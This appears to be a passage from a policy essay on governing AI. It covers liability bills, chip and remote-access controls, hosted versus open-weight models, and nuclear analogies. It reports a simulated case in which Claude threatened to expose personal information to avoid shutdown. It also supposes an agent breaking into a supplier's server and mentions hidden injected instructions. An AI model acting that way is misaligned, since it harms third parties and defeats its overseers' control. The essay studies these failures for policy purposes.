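Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, let the government limit how fast models' abilities grow, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

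Requiring approval before release would give one body a clear duty to decide. No body clearly had that duty under American law when the NRC licensed laser enrichment. But the regulator would have to approve a model before anyone knew most of its uses, which is the difficulty that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A regulator in the Commerce Department would also work alongside officials whose job is to promote American business. This would create some of the same conflict of interest that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission.

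The liability rule comes closest to separating technical safety from use governance. If a company asks an agent to find flaws in the company's own program, and the agent breaks into a supplier's server to finish the job, the agent's developer would be liable to the supplier. If the company had told the agent to attack the supplier, the harm would be intended, and this rule would not make the developer liable.

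Many cases would fall between these. The company might tell the agent to do whatever it takes, or a stranger might hide instructions in the code the agent reads. A court would have to decide whose intentions count, and might divide the blame, as the Florida jury did between Tesla and the driver. Even so, the rule would give engineers a clear goal, preventing actions the customer did not authorize, without requiring them to decide which customers deserve help.

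### Chips, hosted access and open weights

AI chips are the control point that most resembles uranium. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and training a leading model takes a great many of them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes several proposals built on this resemblance. One is O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace," under which countries that regulated advanced AI would share its benefits and withhold key inputs from countries that did not join.

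Sastry and colleagues, who favor governing AI through its hardware, acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. Their purpose is also harder to infer. Uranium enriched to 90 percent has few uses, while the same chip can help forecast the weather or train a model to break into computers. A government that refuses someone a chip therefore blocks the harmless uses along with the harmful ones.

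Chinese developers have also been able to use Nvidia's chips without importing them, through data centers outside China. Since November 19, 2026, an American rule has required a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this remote access entirely. That suggests controlling access to chips can delay a developer considerably, but it doesn't give anyone control over how people use the models the developer has already released.

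Hosted access gives much finer control, because the company running a model receives every request. But that company is often not the developer, as this comparison shows:

| | Hosted by the developer | Installed on a customer's own systems | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can block a request** | The developer | The customer | Whoever runs the model |
| **Who can watch for misuse** | The developer | The customer | Whoever runs the model |
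| **Whether the developer knows the user** | It knows the account | It knows the organization | Usually not |
| **Whether the developer can withdraw the model** | Yes | Only with the customer's cooperation | No |

Fable belongs in the first column and the Pentagon's Claude Gov in the second. Hosted access gives governments stronger control than they have usually had over a product with so many uses, but they depend on a few companies to operate that control.

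Releasing a model's weights permanently removes the developer's control over access, because anyone can download the model, remove its safeguards and run it without telling the developer. The model is then much like a published cipher, except that few organizations could have trained it. Hosting remains a partial control point, because the largest open-weight models need more hardware than most people own, and many users rent the hardware or pay someone else to host the model. Narayanan and Kapoor propose requiring everyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. That would reach ordinary criminals who rent a model, but not a foreign government with its own data center.

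### Comparing AI with nuclear technology and cryptography

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many recommend an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, though most also stress that such an agency might suit AI poorly. Software is harder to inspect than nuclear material, private companies dominate AI research, and governments disagree about the danger. Critics such as Klyman and Piliero think these differences make nuclear-inspired proposals misguided, because nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy.

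Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, show what would probably fail, or make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Boudreaux and colleagues, for example, conclude from the Baruch Plan's failure that rivals will reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

That is a good defense of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't support the argument that separation will work for AI because it worked for reactors. That argument requires the technologies to be alike in the relevant ways. Inspectors could count fuel assemblies, but no one has a comparable way to count harmful uses of a model.

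Some works in Hatz's review bear directly on the division of labor. Baker thinks governments could verify an AI treaty about as well as a nuclear one if they concentrated on chips and developed the methods early. Hickey wants engineers to make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart, which would give designers part of the work of governing use. Stafford and colleagues modeled races to develop a technology and found that investing in safety can increase the overall risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. This supports Krueger's "ditch of danger," although the results of such models depend heavily on their assumptions.

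Cryptography is a better comparison for open weights, which anyone can copy, than for hosted models, which stay on a company's servers. The limit on key length is also a reason to ask whether restricting AI would make the technology itself less safe. Filters that block help with cyberattacks don't necessarily make a model less reliable in other tasks, though Fable's new classifier also blocked some help for honest programmers.

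### Which parts might still be separable

Some AI behavior is a failure no matter who the user is. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude a goal and access to a simulated company's email. When Claude learned that managers planned to shut it down, it threatened to reveal personal information about someone unless they dropped the plan. Engineers can call that a failure without knowing what the company makes.

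Other failures mix malfunction with misuse. Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop, where employees talked it into steep discounts and it sold metal cubes below cost. A later version at the Wall Street Journal's offices gave away a PlayStation 5. The customers were exploiting the agent, but a competent shopkeeper would have resisted them. An engineer can still set a useful goal in this case, because the shop's owner has decided what the agent is for.

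Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a different division. They would separate "capability control," which sets firm limits on what a model may do even when someone tries to get around them, from alignment, which depends more on context and preferences. Developers could apply these limits by filtering the training data, altering the trained model or checking its inputs and outputs. Different teams could work on each goal, and a government could set the limits. But engineers would still have to build them, so the proposal separates the decision about use from the engineering more than it separates the organizations.

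Narrow products are easier to divide than general models. McDermid and colleagues give the example of AI that plans ships' voyages, which a maritime regulator could assess much as it assesses other equipment. The regulator knows the shipping companies and the hazards at sea. It lacks the authority and staff to judge the underlying model's other uses, so McDermid and colleagues would leave those to a national AI regulator and have the two regulators exchange information.

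A narrow product can still inherit a fault from the general model inside it. If ships, airlines and railways all relied on one model for bookings, a single fault could disrupt them together, and each regulator would see only the disruption in its own industry. Sharing a model also defeats some kinds of backup, because a second AI system that checks the first one's work gives little protection against mistakes both learned from the same data.

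### The case for separation and the case against it

The best argument for separation is that AI developers have no special right to decide how everyone else may use a technology. An engineer may know how often a model makes mistakes, but not whether a police force should be allowed to use it. The Pentagon dispute shows how quickly a developer's own rules can lead to a political fight. Regulators and courts can hear from the people affected and change a rule that turns out badly. Some of the technical problems are also well defined without input from regulators or courts. A model that deceives its user or breaks into computers without permission would be dangerous under any law, and engineers would leave those problems unsolved if they waited for a perfect system for governing use. Hosted access also gives governments a practical way to enforce rules on use, which they never had for ciphers.

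The best argument against dividing AI this way is that each request needs a decision within seconds, and at present the developer's software usually makes it. A legislature can forbid help with cyberattacks, but only the model and the filters around it can apply the rule before the answer goes out. Whoever trains them must decide how to handle ambiguous requests, and will either help some criminals or turn away some honest users. Releasing the weights is also a decision about use, because the developer can then no longer refuse anyone. As Krueger warned, progress on alignment can also leave whoever governs use with more to do.

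The arguments favor separation for narrow products and for behavior that no user wants, but weigh against it for general models. A government could still make more of the decisions about general models than it does now, such as who qualifies for a less restricted model, how many honest requests a filter may block, and who hears an appeal. If a company refused someone's request to check their own program, that person could then appeal outside the company.
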